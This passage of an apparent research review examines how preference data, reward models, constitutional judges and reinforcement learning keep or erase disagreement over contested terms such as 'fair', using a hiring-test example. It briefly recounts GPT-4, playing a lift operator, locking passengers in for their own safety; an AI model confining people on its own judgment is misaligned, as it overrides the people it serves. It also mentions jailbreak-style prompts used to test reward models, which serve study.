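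*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) used Spectrum Tuning in a competition to predict how individual raters judged irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The system won both parts of the competition, but Spectrum Tuning helped significantly on only one of the four datasets, irony. Including many of a rater's earlier judgments in the prompt mattered more. Spectrum Tuning may therefore add little for someone who already has many judgments from the people they want to model.

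### Describing a group or a person

An earlier method, *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), leaves the language model unchanged and adds a separate network that predicts how much a group will favour each possible answer. In each training step, the network receives some of one group's preferences and predicts the rest. After training on many groups, it can adapt to a new one from about 15 to 20 survey questions without further training.

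Its predictions matched people's answers better than the next-best method's did, by an average of 7.1% for American demographic groups and 8.4% for 14 countries. Simply putting examples of a group's answers in the prompt made the models match the American groups less well than giving no information about the group.

The network only scores existing answers, so to change what a model writes, a developer has to use the scores to choose between candidate answers or as a reward in training. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues define a group as any collection of people, so a developer could train on people who hold reading B instead of on a demographic group such as women or Southerners.

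In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain those ratings. A second model, trained for this task, predicts the person's other ratings from the profile alone.

The researchers measured a description's usefulness by how much it lowered the second model's loss. For example, if the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with the original ratings and 0.86 with the profile, the profile preserves 0.14 ÷ 0.20, or 70%, of the useful information in the ratings. On all four large datasets, profiles written by the strongest model tested preserved more than 70%. They were also more informative than demographic details, except on a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology predict a great deal.

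Changing the profile changed the predictions in sensible ways. For choosing not to get a vaccine, the predicted probability of an "immoral" rating was 94% with a profile that put the collective good first, while the probability of a "moral" rating was 92% with a profile built on individual liberty. An instruction to apply reading B should affect a verdict about the hiring rule just as clearly.

Raters' profiles can also reveal how they read a concept. When the researchers sorted raters of toxic language into two groups, each with a shared profile, they kept 60% of the useful information. One profile included a "narrow definition of toxicity" and the other a "sensitivity to potential harm". With four profiles, the groups cut across demographic groups. Raters may differ partly in where they set the threshold rather than in what they think "toxic" means, but a developer could show them such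 profiles and ask which it is.

A profile is still a guess, because different values can produce the same ratings. If an employer has called several written tests unfair, the profile might list a concern for equal results when the employer was thinking of unequal schooling. But the employer can read the profile and correct it, unlike a hidden set of numbers.

### What steering leaves to the user

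Steering helps an employment lawyer who knows the alternative readings, but not an employer who asks only whether a rule is fair, because the model then uses its default reading. The 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed concentrate on steerable and distributional pluralism, neither of which requires a model to mention other readings. Steering also lets an employer choose whichever reading approves the rule already in use. A faithful answer should therefore name the reading it applies, so that an applicant who sees the answer can challenge that choice.

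Group labels are a poor way to state a reading, because the model has to guess which reading is meant unless the prompt names it. In the earlier invented population, women split 40/45/15 between readings A, B and C. A model told to answer "as a woman would" might always choose B, the most common reading among women, which would misrepresent 55% of them. Always choosing A would misrepresent 60%, so the label improves accuracy very little and adds a stereotype.

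A model that can be steered faithfully to a stated reading can also be steered to a bad one. Spectrum-tuned models are trained to follow a description regardless of its content, and Group Preference Optimization can reproduce a group's harmful preferences.

The Spectrum-tuned models are also not chat assistants. On a test of following precise instructions, Gemma scored 0.41 after Spectrum Tuning and 0.81 after ordinary instruction tuning. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that covering many answers and following instructions may conflict so much that developers will need separate models. But when they applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models, the resulting models matched distributions just as well and produced nearly as many distinct valid answers from a description (33.4 compared with 36.7). The narrowing of a chat model's answers is therefore at least partly reversible, though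 this experiment didn't measure how well the resulting models could still hold a conversation.

For now, a developer could use a Spectrum-tuned model internally to write candidate answers based on readings A, B and C for raters to compare.

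## Preference data and reward models that keep disagreement

After raters compare candidate answers based on readings A, B and C, the developer usually fits a reward model to their choices. The standard model is Bradley–Terry (1952), which gives each answer a single score. Populations that disagree in very different ways can produce the same scores.

### What a single score hides

The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a prediction about raters:

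probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer over the other. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that calls the written test fair over one that calls it unfair, the gap is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. At least three kinds of rater population would produce that gap.

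| Population | Two raters disagree with each other | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm split: 60% always choose "fair", 40% always choose "unfair" | 48% | 0% | 48 points |
| Shared doubt: everyone leans slightly towards "fair" and chooses it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 points |
| Mostly neutral: 20% always choose "fair", 80% see nothing between the answers and guess | 48% | 40% | 8 points |

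A developer would want to keep both answers when raters are firmly split, but would have little reason to when they share the same doubt. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot tell such populations apart, however many votes the developer collects. They also prove that the difference in the last column depends only on lasting disagreement between raters, so asking some raters the same question twice is enough to measure it. To find out how many raters are neutral, the developer must also offer a "no preference" option.

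Repeating a few questions can rule out the extreme cases. If ten raters answer twice and none changes their answer, shared doubt is very unlikely, because it would produce that result only 0.1% of the time (0.52¹⁰). But the proof assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, and Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. Real raters would need a long gap between answers, like the month or more that Weber-Genzel and colleagues left before showing raters their explanations again. Consistency also doesn't prove that a rater is applying a reading, since a rater who always prefers the shorter answer is consistent too.

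A developer can ask each rater about several related rules instead of repeating one question. If raters are firmly split, a person who holds reading A would choose "fair" for nearly all of ten similar rules. If they all share the same doubt, each would choose it for about six. This assumes that people apply the same reading to each rule, and it requires data that link each rater's choices, as PRISM and Community Alignment do.

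### Pooled votes as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

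Suppose the example population ranks three answers, each based on one reading, as follows:

- 60% rank them A, B, C
- 30% rank them B, C, A
- 10% rank them C, B, A

Answer A beats each of the others 60% to 40%, so its count is 0.60. B gets 40% against A and 90% against C, for a count of 0.65. C gets 40% against A and 10% against B, for a count of 0.25. B therefore gets the highest reward, although 60% of people put A first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would predict that 54% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

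So pooling can favour a widespread second choice over the most common reading, depending on which other answers the raters saw. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO also follows the Borda count, with each comparison weighted by how often the competing answer appears in the data. If answers based on A and B are equally common in the example, B wins only when answers based on C make up more than a quarter of the dataset. A developer who adds answers based on C to give its supporters something to choose could therefore reverse the order of A and B without any rater changing their mind. In an example from the paper, raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two.

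The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who hold reading A pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would drop to 0.35 and A would win.

The count also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it, even though the few who need it lose a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone are not, in general, enough to determine which answer has the highest average value to people. Shirali and colleagues treat that average as the proper goal for a single model, and show that pairing each choice with another by the same rater allows an approximate correction to DPO. The average suits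 the grant example, where some customers have more at stake than others, but it suits disputes over fairness less well, because feeling strongly about a reading doesn't make it more legitimate.

### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the reward model produces a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts choices with

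probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as the rater's reading, affects the choice.

They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was more harmless, and they did not tell the reward model which standard applied. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. The proportion was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

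The ranges can also be used to make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts. When the fixed-list version scored each answer by the bottom of its range, that rate dropped to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

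That cautious scoring would work badly for the hiring question. Any answer that commits to one reading displeases someone, so every clear answer would score low and the model would learn to be vague. The ranges are more useful for finding questions that need more raters or a closer look.

The score ranges are also hard to interpret. A 60/40 split only requires the fraction inside Φ to be about 0.25, which fits a small difference in means with narrow ranges or a large difference with wide ones. The reward model has to infer which from patterns across many comparisons. Even then, a wide range may reflect doubt shared by the raters as easily as firm disagreement between them, and it doesn't show which raters would give the high scores.

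### Separate rewards for groups of raters

A developer who has several comparisons from each rater can fit more than one reward model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) do this without knowing in advance which group each rater belongs to. They start with a chosen number of reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They then retrain each model on its raters' comparisons, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.

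In their test, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters, half with one set of preferences and half with another. The procedure had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. They also tested a single reward model when one group had ten times as many raters as the other. It predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

Separating readings would be harder than separating these simulated preferences. To tell raters who hold B from raters who hold C, the developer would need them to compare answers that reach the same verdict for different reasons.

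Using the group rewards, Chakraborty and colleagues repeatedly find the group with the lowest average reward and train the language model to raise that average. This "max-min" rule maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose there are three groups of raters, each with its own reading of a concept. Raters give 1 to an answer based on their own reading, 0 to an answer based on another, and 0.5 to an answer that explains all three.

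| Answer | Holders of A (60%) | Holders of B (30%) | Holders of C (10%) | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All three readings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Maximising the average selects the answer based on reading A, while max-min selects the one that covers all three readings. Max-min can therefore favour Overton pluralism, if people give some credit to answers that explain other readings alongside their own. If they gave such answers no credit, max-min would make the model answer from each reading a third of the time, however many people held it.

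In three experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's by the smaller group's standards. The trained model's answers won 56 to 60% of comparisons after max-min training, but only 45 to 46% after training on a single reward from the ten-to-one data. Training on a single reward from equal numbers of raters in each group raised this to 52 to 54%, so much of the improvement may come from balancing the groups. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance.

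A more basic objection, raised in later work, is that max-min requires a common scale that the comparisons don't provide. Comparisons show only the differences between a rater's scores, so adding 1 to every score in one group changes none of that group's predicted choices, but it can change which group looks worst off. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards gives a ranking of the answers that doesn't depend on such arbitrary shifts in the scores. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

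The max-min rule can also give a small group with an indefensible view great influence over the model. If a group read "qualified" as including being a man, any decent answer would score low with that group, and the rule would keep pushing the model toward the group's preferences. The developer has to decide which readings are legitimate before applying the rule.

### A reward that adapts to each rater

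People's readings may not fall into a few neat groups. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) replaced the groups with a learned description of each rater. An encoder network condenses a few of a rater's comparisons, typically two to eight, into a short list of numbers. The reward model uses this list and the answer to produce a score. Training favours accurate predictions of the rater's other choices, and a KL penalty keeps the lists close to a standard normal distribution.

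The first experiments simulated two kinds of user, one who preferred the more helpful answer and one who preferred the more honest one, and left out pairs of answers on which the two agreed. With the new method, a reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 75% of choices, compared with 50% for an ordinary reward model. Distributional preference learning also scored 50%, since it doesn't adapt to the user. With four kinds of user, the new method scored 61% and the ordinary reward model 53%.

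Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method can fail completely. With four kinds of user and two newer Llama 3 models, the encoder produced almost the same output for every user at all three strengths of the KL penalty they tried. Accuracy was about 57%, the same as with a single reward. They suggest this happens because the reward model can predict many choices from the answers alone, and because ignoring the user reduces the KL penalty to zero. The different models may explain why the 2024 results were better, but a system built to keep disagreement can evidently become a pooled reward model without any obvious sign.

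To fix this, they invent an opposite for each rater by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every comparison. They train the encoder so that this swap reverses the signs of the numbers it produces, which it cannot do if it ignores the choices. Together with two changes to how the system builds and uses the numbers, this raised accuracy by about 4.5 to 5 points, to around 62%, with four kinds of user, but by only about one point with two kinds. A developer using any such method should check that the scores change when a rater's earlier choices change.

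Both studies simulated users with GPT-4's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so neither shows that an encoder can infer a person's reading of "fair".

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) present a method that works without linking training comparisons to raters. For each comparison, they subtract the numerical representation of the rejected option from that of the preferred one, then find the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers to a few comparisons then determine how much weight each direction gets. So far they have tested the method on simulated driving and robot control, where objectives such as speed and avoiding collisions are much easier to define than readings of a concept.

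### Sets of rewards that match the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) also works without rater identities, but its method aims to match the population's votes rather than describe individuals. It trains a set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. In the example election, three reward models with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-B-A and weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would be perfectly calibrated.

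So would a different set. Consider four reward models with these rankings and weights:

- A, B, C: 50%
- B, A, C: 10%
- B, C, A: 30%
- C, A, B: 10%

They also prefer A to B by 60 to 40, A to C by 60 to 40, and B to C by 90 to 10. But now only 50% rank A first, and 40% rank B first. Pairwise votes can't determine which set reflects the real population, so a calibrated set may still misstate how many people hold each reading. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking for rankings or for the best of several answers. In the example, asking raters for their favourite of the three answers would show which set is right. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly reports research suggesting that two-way comparisons may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences, and that developers may need three-way feedback.

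A calibrated set of reward models can be small. If a developer could use the true preferences of k randomly chosen people as reward models, the expected squared error for any pair would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 people would be enough to keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this form, and also prove that a developer can remove the most extreme reward models with little effect on calibration if the cut-off is generous enough.

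This pruning risks removing legitimate minority readings, because it measures how much a reward model disagrees with the population, not whether its reading is legitimate. In the example, a reward model that ranks the answers C-B-A disagrees with a randomly chosen person on 70% of comparisons, while the A-B-C model disagrees on 30%. A developer who removed every reward model that disagreed more than twice as often as the best one would remove reading C.

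In practice, nobody knows the true preferences of 25 people for every possible answer. Halpern and colleagues therefore train the first reward model on the vote shares, train each later one on the errors that remain, and adjust the weights each time. They built sets of eight reward models for four datasets, three of which had human raters. Two to four reward models were enough to match the votes better than any single reward model that always scores the majority's choice higher.

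That is a weak baseline, because a reward model that always predicts the majority choice treats a 60/40 split as 100/0, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60/40. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a set of reward models predicts votes better than one ordinary reward model. Unlike a single model, a set provides several different rankings, each of which can be used to train a separate language model. The researchers ranked 100 answers to the same prompt with each reward model and got different rankings, but they did not train the language models. Because each later reward model is trained to correct the errors of earlier ones, it need not correspond to a reading that anyone holds.

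### Combining models of communities

Another way to keep perspectives apart is to give them separate language models. Feng and colleagues introduced one such method, Modular Pluralism, in 2024. Poddar and colleagues describe it as using smaller models trained on data from particular communities. These work alongside a main language model. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) lists Modular Pluralism among the few methods that serve all three pluralistic aims.

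One collection of models could answer the hiring question in three ways. For an Overton answer, each community model drafts a response and the main model combines the drafts. For a steerable answer, the system uses the draft from the community the user names. For a distributional answer, it weights each community model by that community's share of the population.

The modular design lets a developer add a model for a missing community without retraining the others. But a community can be as divided as a demographic group, and a model trained on its writing may give only its most common reading. A developer could instead train one small model for each reading, using text by people who hold it. The main model may also drop reading C when it combines the drafts, or reduce it to a vague remark about "other considerations". A developer could catch this by checking the combined answer against the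 drafts.

### Averaging the rewards at the end

A developer can preserve disagreement through every step so far and still lose it by averaging the rewards into one score to train a single model. Take the three groups who give 1 to an answer based on their own reading and 0 to the others. The average rewards are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. With a reference model at 60/30/10 and β at 0.1, the exact solution for reward maximisation gives

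- A: 0.60 × exp(0.6/0.1) ≈ 242
- B: 0.30 × exp(0.3/0.1) ≈ 6.0
- C: 0.10 × exp(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.27

or about 97.5%, 2.4% and 0.1%. Training a separate model on each group's reward would give three models that almost always answer from their own reading. Choosing among them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would keep the population's proportions. Both systems use the same three reward models and differ only in when they combine them.

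Even if a reward model records the split between two answers perfectly, the trained language model can still give the more popular answer almost every time. A 60/40 vote corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 58. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would give the more popular one 98% of the time and the one that 40% of people prefer only 2% of the time.

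*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents disagreement in detail, then compresses it into a single score. The method turns each rater's judgment into a range that allows for uncertainty, then combines all the raters and criteria into a consensus score between 0 and 1. This score is the soft label used to train a single model with DPO. When estimating the consensus, the method gives less weight to raters who are far from it, and can give the furthest none at all. Pan and colleagues report that it preserves minority preferences better than rival methods. On disputed items, though, they measure success by how close the model's predicted preference comes to 50%. This can show that the model avoids taking sides between two answers, but not that it can give the reading behind each one.

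Keeping several language models avoids the averaging, but the developer must train and run them all and decide which answers a user sees. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing a selection of the answers, letting the user choose a model, or drawing one at random. Only the first option shows the user that there are several readings. Halpern and colleagues also caution that on highly contested questions a neutral answer may be safer than one that mirrors the population, though they note that neutral wording can also be slanted.

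## Training from written principles that contain contested terms

A developer can replace most human raters with a language model that judges answers by written principles, such as "choose the less harmful response". Such principles rarely specify how to interpret a term like "harmful", so the judge model supplies an interpretation.

### How a principle becomes training data

The best-known version of this method comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022). Anthropic's researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness, so they wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had a model apply them. They also hoped to make the rules behind a model's behaviour more transparent and to change the objective without collecting new human feedback.

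*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful responds to requests that may be harmful. A copy of the model criticises each response in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the response. After several rounds with different principles, the developer fine-tunes a model on the revised responses. In the second phase, this new model writes pairs of responses, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better follows a random principle, and reinforcement learning uses these picks as preference data.

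The critic or judge gives a contested word a working meaning each time it applies the principle. He and colleagues note that a model told to minimise harm could count only physical harm in one case and include other kinds in the next. Later training then teaches the model whatever the judge decided. Suppose the principle is "choose the fairer response". One answer approves an employer's written test because everyone takes it, and the other rejects the test because the pass rates are unequal. A judge that applies reading A picks the first answer, and the preference data record only that choice. A pool of human raters would at least have included some people who hold reading B.

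A judge that switches between readings doesn't preserve them either, because a single reward model trained on its judgments would score the more frequent reading higher, as it would with pooled human votes. Reinforcement learning could then nearly eliminate the other reading.

### How often judge models disagree

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. They asked five open models whether the answers in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in over 85% of conversations. One required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other to recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

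These rates count a conversation as disputed if even one of the five judges dissents, so ordinary mistakes can raise them quickly. If every question had a clear answer and each judge independently got it wrong 13% of the time, the panel would disagree in half of the conversations (1 − 0.87⁵ − 0.13⁵ ≈ 0.50). For the panel to disagree in 85% of them, each judge would have to be wrong about 32% of the time, so mistakes alone probably don't explain the disagreement over the two most disputed rules.

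The remaining disagreement need not be about values, though. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, judges may differ over whether a rule about humanity's benefit applies at all. Constitutional AI doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies. He and colleagues also changed each rule from a choice between two answers into a requirement that a single answer must meet. Two judges could disagree about whether an answer shows enough concern for humanity and still agree on which of two answers shows more. So the 85% figure doesn't measure how often judges would disagree in the comparisons Constitutional AI uses.

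In another test, they told each judge to interpret a rule broadly and then narrowly, and selected the conversations where this reversed the verdict. They then checked which verdict the judge gave without either instruction. All five models leaned towards broad interpretations on average, but most read a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism more narrowly. Switching to a different judge model could therefore change what a constitution means in practice, even if its text stays the same.

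### Getting the judges to agree

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, using 12 strategies adapted mostly from the canons that courts apply to statutes. On the five rules that divided the panel most, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when judges had no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

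Restricting the permitted strategies can increase disagreement, although the paper by He and colleagues argues that it never does. The paper measures disagreement by entropy, which for two possible verdicts is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If 11 of 12 strategies lead to "complies" and one leads to "violates", the entropy is about 0.41. Keeping only the dissenting strategy and one of the others raises it to 1. A developer therefore has to test whether a particular restriction reduces disagreement.

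The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording using all 12 strategies. The researchers either kept the wording that produced the least disagreement in each round or trained the small model by rewarding agreement and closeness to the original text. Disagreement on 5,000 new conversations fell sharply for all five rules they tried.

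| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, reputation and property rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
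| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a duty to support something with a duty not to violate it. A cake recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it clearly complies with the new wording, as do most ordinary responses. Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But if a user praised cruelty, the original rule would require the model to object, while the revised one would let it change the subject. The procedure selected the weaker duty because it produced agreement, without anyone deciding that it was the right one. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the revised rules match the rule-maker's intent.

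### Whether the judges should agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this work treats disagreement as noise. In their view, the judges disagree about "humanity's benefit" because the phrase has several defensible moral readings. They argue that the rule leaves the choice of reading to a model, with no identifiable decision-maker and no procedure for challenging the result. Agreement among the judges would only hide that choice, and could be worse than disagreement because it would suggest that one reading is uniquely correct.

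The objection is convincing for the rewritten rules, where an automatic search settled a moral question. But it relies too heavily on the 85% figure, since some of those disagreements may have been about whether the rule was relevant. Disagreement among five models also doesn't show that every position is defensible.

The best argument for consistency is that people need to be able to predict what a system will do. He et al. had GPT-4 play the operator of a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The model learned from a passenger that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in for their own safety, then later released them because further confinement might do more harm than good. Both interpretations of "harm" are defensible, but passengers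 need to know which one applies before they get in. For similar reasons, American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement. He et al. accept that ambiguity is sometimes a legitimate choice, but they consider it riskier in AI training, which has nothing like the appeals and precedents that limit it in law.

Specific rules can also make a choice of reading easier to contest. An applicant can dispute a published rule that fairness means the same standard for everyone much more easily than an instruction to "be fair". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that the company's rules should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". The company expects ambiguity to cause more harm as models grow more capable, and doesn't expect greater intelligence to settle trade-offs between values.

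This answers part of the objection, because a reading is no longer hidden once named people have chosen and published it. It doesn't help an employer who has never seen the rules and gets a single verdict from the model. A developer could choose one reading for the model's own conduct, such as when to refuse a dangerous request, and still train the model to explain several readings when a user asks what fairness requires.

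### "Unbiased" as equal treatment

Different models can also end up with the same reading of a term without anyone having chosen it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when it is right to treat groups differently. Some cases depend on facts, such as the American military draft applying only to men, while others depend on value judgments, such as that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may be more harmful than calling a girl one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who share an author with this study, report that it found models consistently ignored group differences when asked for "unbiased" answers.

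Ignoring the difference is a mistake when the question is about the draft, but on value questions it is ambiguity collapse. The model treats "unbiased" as something close to reading A, when other conceptions of fairness require attention to group differences. If a judge model has the same default, a principle such as "choose the less biased response" would lead it to penalize answers that mention unequal pass rates or unequal schooling. The finding is about prompts, so it doesn't show how strongly such a principle would affect a trained model. But Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire.

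*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can recognise relevant group differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. The paper tests a two-step method in which the model first identifies the differences that matter in the context and then makes the decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision directly. A developer could build the same two steps into the critique stage of Constitutional AI, which would make answers based on B or C more likely. However, the benchmarks measure how often a model reaches the expected verdict, so a higher score does not show that the model recognised several legitimate verdicts.

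### What the laboratories' documents say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, handles fairness differently depending on the task. When a model helps someone make a decision, it must not favour people by demographic traits "unless legally or contextually required", and users can't override this rule. In one example, identical proofs by students called Mike and Maria must receive the same score. The rule is close to reading A, but its exception is open to interpretation. A supporter of reading C could argue that unequal schooling is a context that requires different treatment.

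When a user asks a moral question, the model should by default present relevant context and varying perspectives without taking a side. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it may explain that supporters want to make opportunities more equal and that critics consider the policy a form of discrimination. It should give the strongest arguments for each position, and give each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. It should avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, and say plainly, for example, that slavery is wrong.

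Under these rules, an employer who asks whether the written test is fair should hear about several readings, while one who asks for a ranking of applicants should get something close to reading A. The proportional rule might leave little room for reading C, which has 10% support. Businesses that build products on the model can also override the balanced default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. The company's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes don't concern fairness or controversial questions, though they include minor edits that aren't specified.

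Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic has shifted from rigid rules to principle-based reasoning and uses its new constitution to rank responses and create synthetic training data. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, points out that the constitution also contains definitions, examples and ranked priorities, which leave less room for interpretation. The disagreement rates that He and colleagues measured apply to the 2023 rules and may not hold for the new constitution.

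Anthropic says in *Claude's constitution* that it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. People disagree about what many of these concepts mean, so a broad principle leaves the model more choice between readings than a detailed rule would. The model could consider several readings, but it could also settle on one without anyone noticing. Claude uses the constitution to write many kinds of training data, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, so one model's habitual reading of a word could pass to the next.

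### Keeping the judges' split

A developer could assign readings A, B and C to three different judges and keep their disagreement as a soft label. Given an answer that approves the written test and one that rejects it, the judge with reading A would prefer the approval and the other two the rejection. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the label would be 60/40 in favour of approval, but equal weights would make it 67/33 in favour of rejection, so the choice of weights can decide which answer is favoured. Weights that reflect how many people hold each reading have to come from a survey, because a panel of models can't supply them. The label should also record which judge preferred which answer, or it will again fail to distinguish B from C, which both favour rejection.

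This method needs to know the share of reasonable interpreters who reach each verdict, a quantity that He and colleagues already define. They used it only as something to minimise and didn't train an assistant to match it. The max-min and FGD-Align experiments tested parts of the idea, but not with rival readings of a moral term. A direct test would train two models on the same pairs of answers, one with a single judge's picks and the other with the share of interpreters who prefer each answer, and then count the readings each model gives for new questions about fairness.

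The judges would also have to apply their assigned readings faithfully. He and colleagues caution that an interpretive strategy is limited by how well the model can follow it. A judge told to apply reading C might revert to reading A.

Soft labels would be a poor choice for rules about dangerous requests. If 60% of judges considered a request harmful and the trained model refused it 60% of the time, a user who asked three times would have a 78% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.6³). The judges' disagreement is more useful here as a sign to the rule writers that a word needs a definition.

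## Reinforcement learning objectives that keep several good answers

Reinforcement learning is usually the last training step, so it can remove readings that earlier steps preserved. A developer may approve answers based on readings A, B and C and give them similar rewards, yet still end up with a model that answers only from reading A. Several research groups have therefore changed the objective that this step maximises.

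### How a common answer pulls ahead

When a model simply maximises its average reward, with no KL penalty, each training step changes an answer's raw score in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this rule and attribute the loss of variety to its first factor. A model learns only from answers it produces, so a common answer gets more updates than an equally good rare one. Those updates make the common answer even more common, so it gets still more updates.

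The paper concludes that a model must end up with one outcome even when several earn the same reward. Under the paper's own update rule, this depends on which other answers the model produces. If A, B and C are the only answers and each earns 1, every reward equals the average and every update is zero. The 60/30/10 split then stays the same, apart from random drift caused by sampling.

The split does change if some answers are worse. Suppose half of the model's answers are garbled and earn 0, while the other half earn 1 and split 60/30/10 among readings A, B and C. The average reward is 0.5, so the updates are 0.15 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.025 for C. In an idealised run, the good answers would split about 79/17/4 when 5% of answers were still garbled, and about 88/9/2 when 1% were. A model could therefore lose reading C while learning something unrelated, such as how to write clearly.

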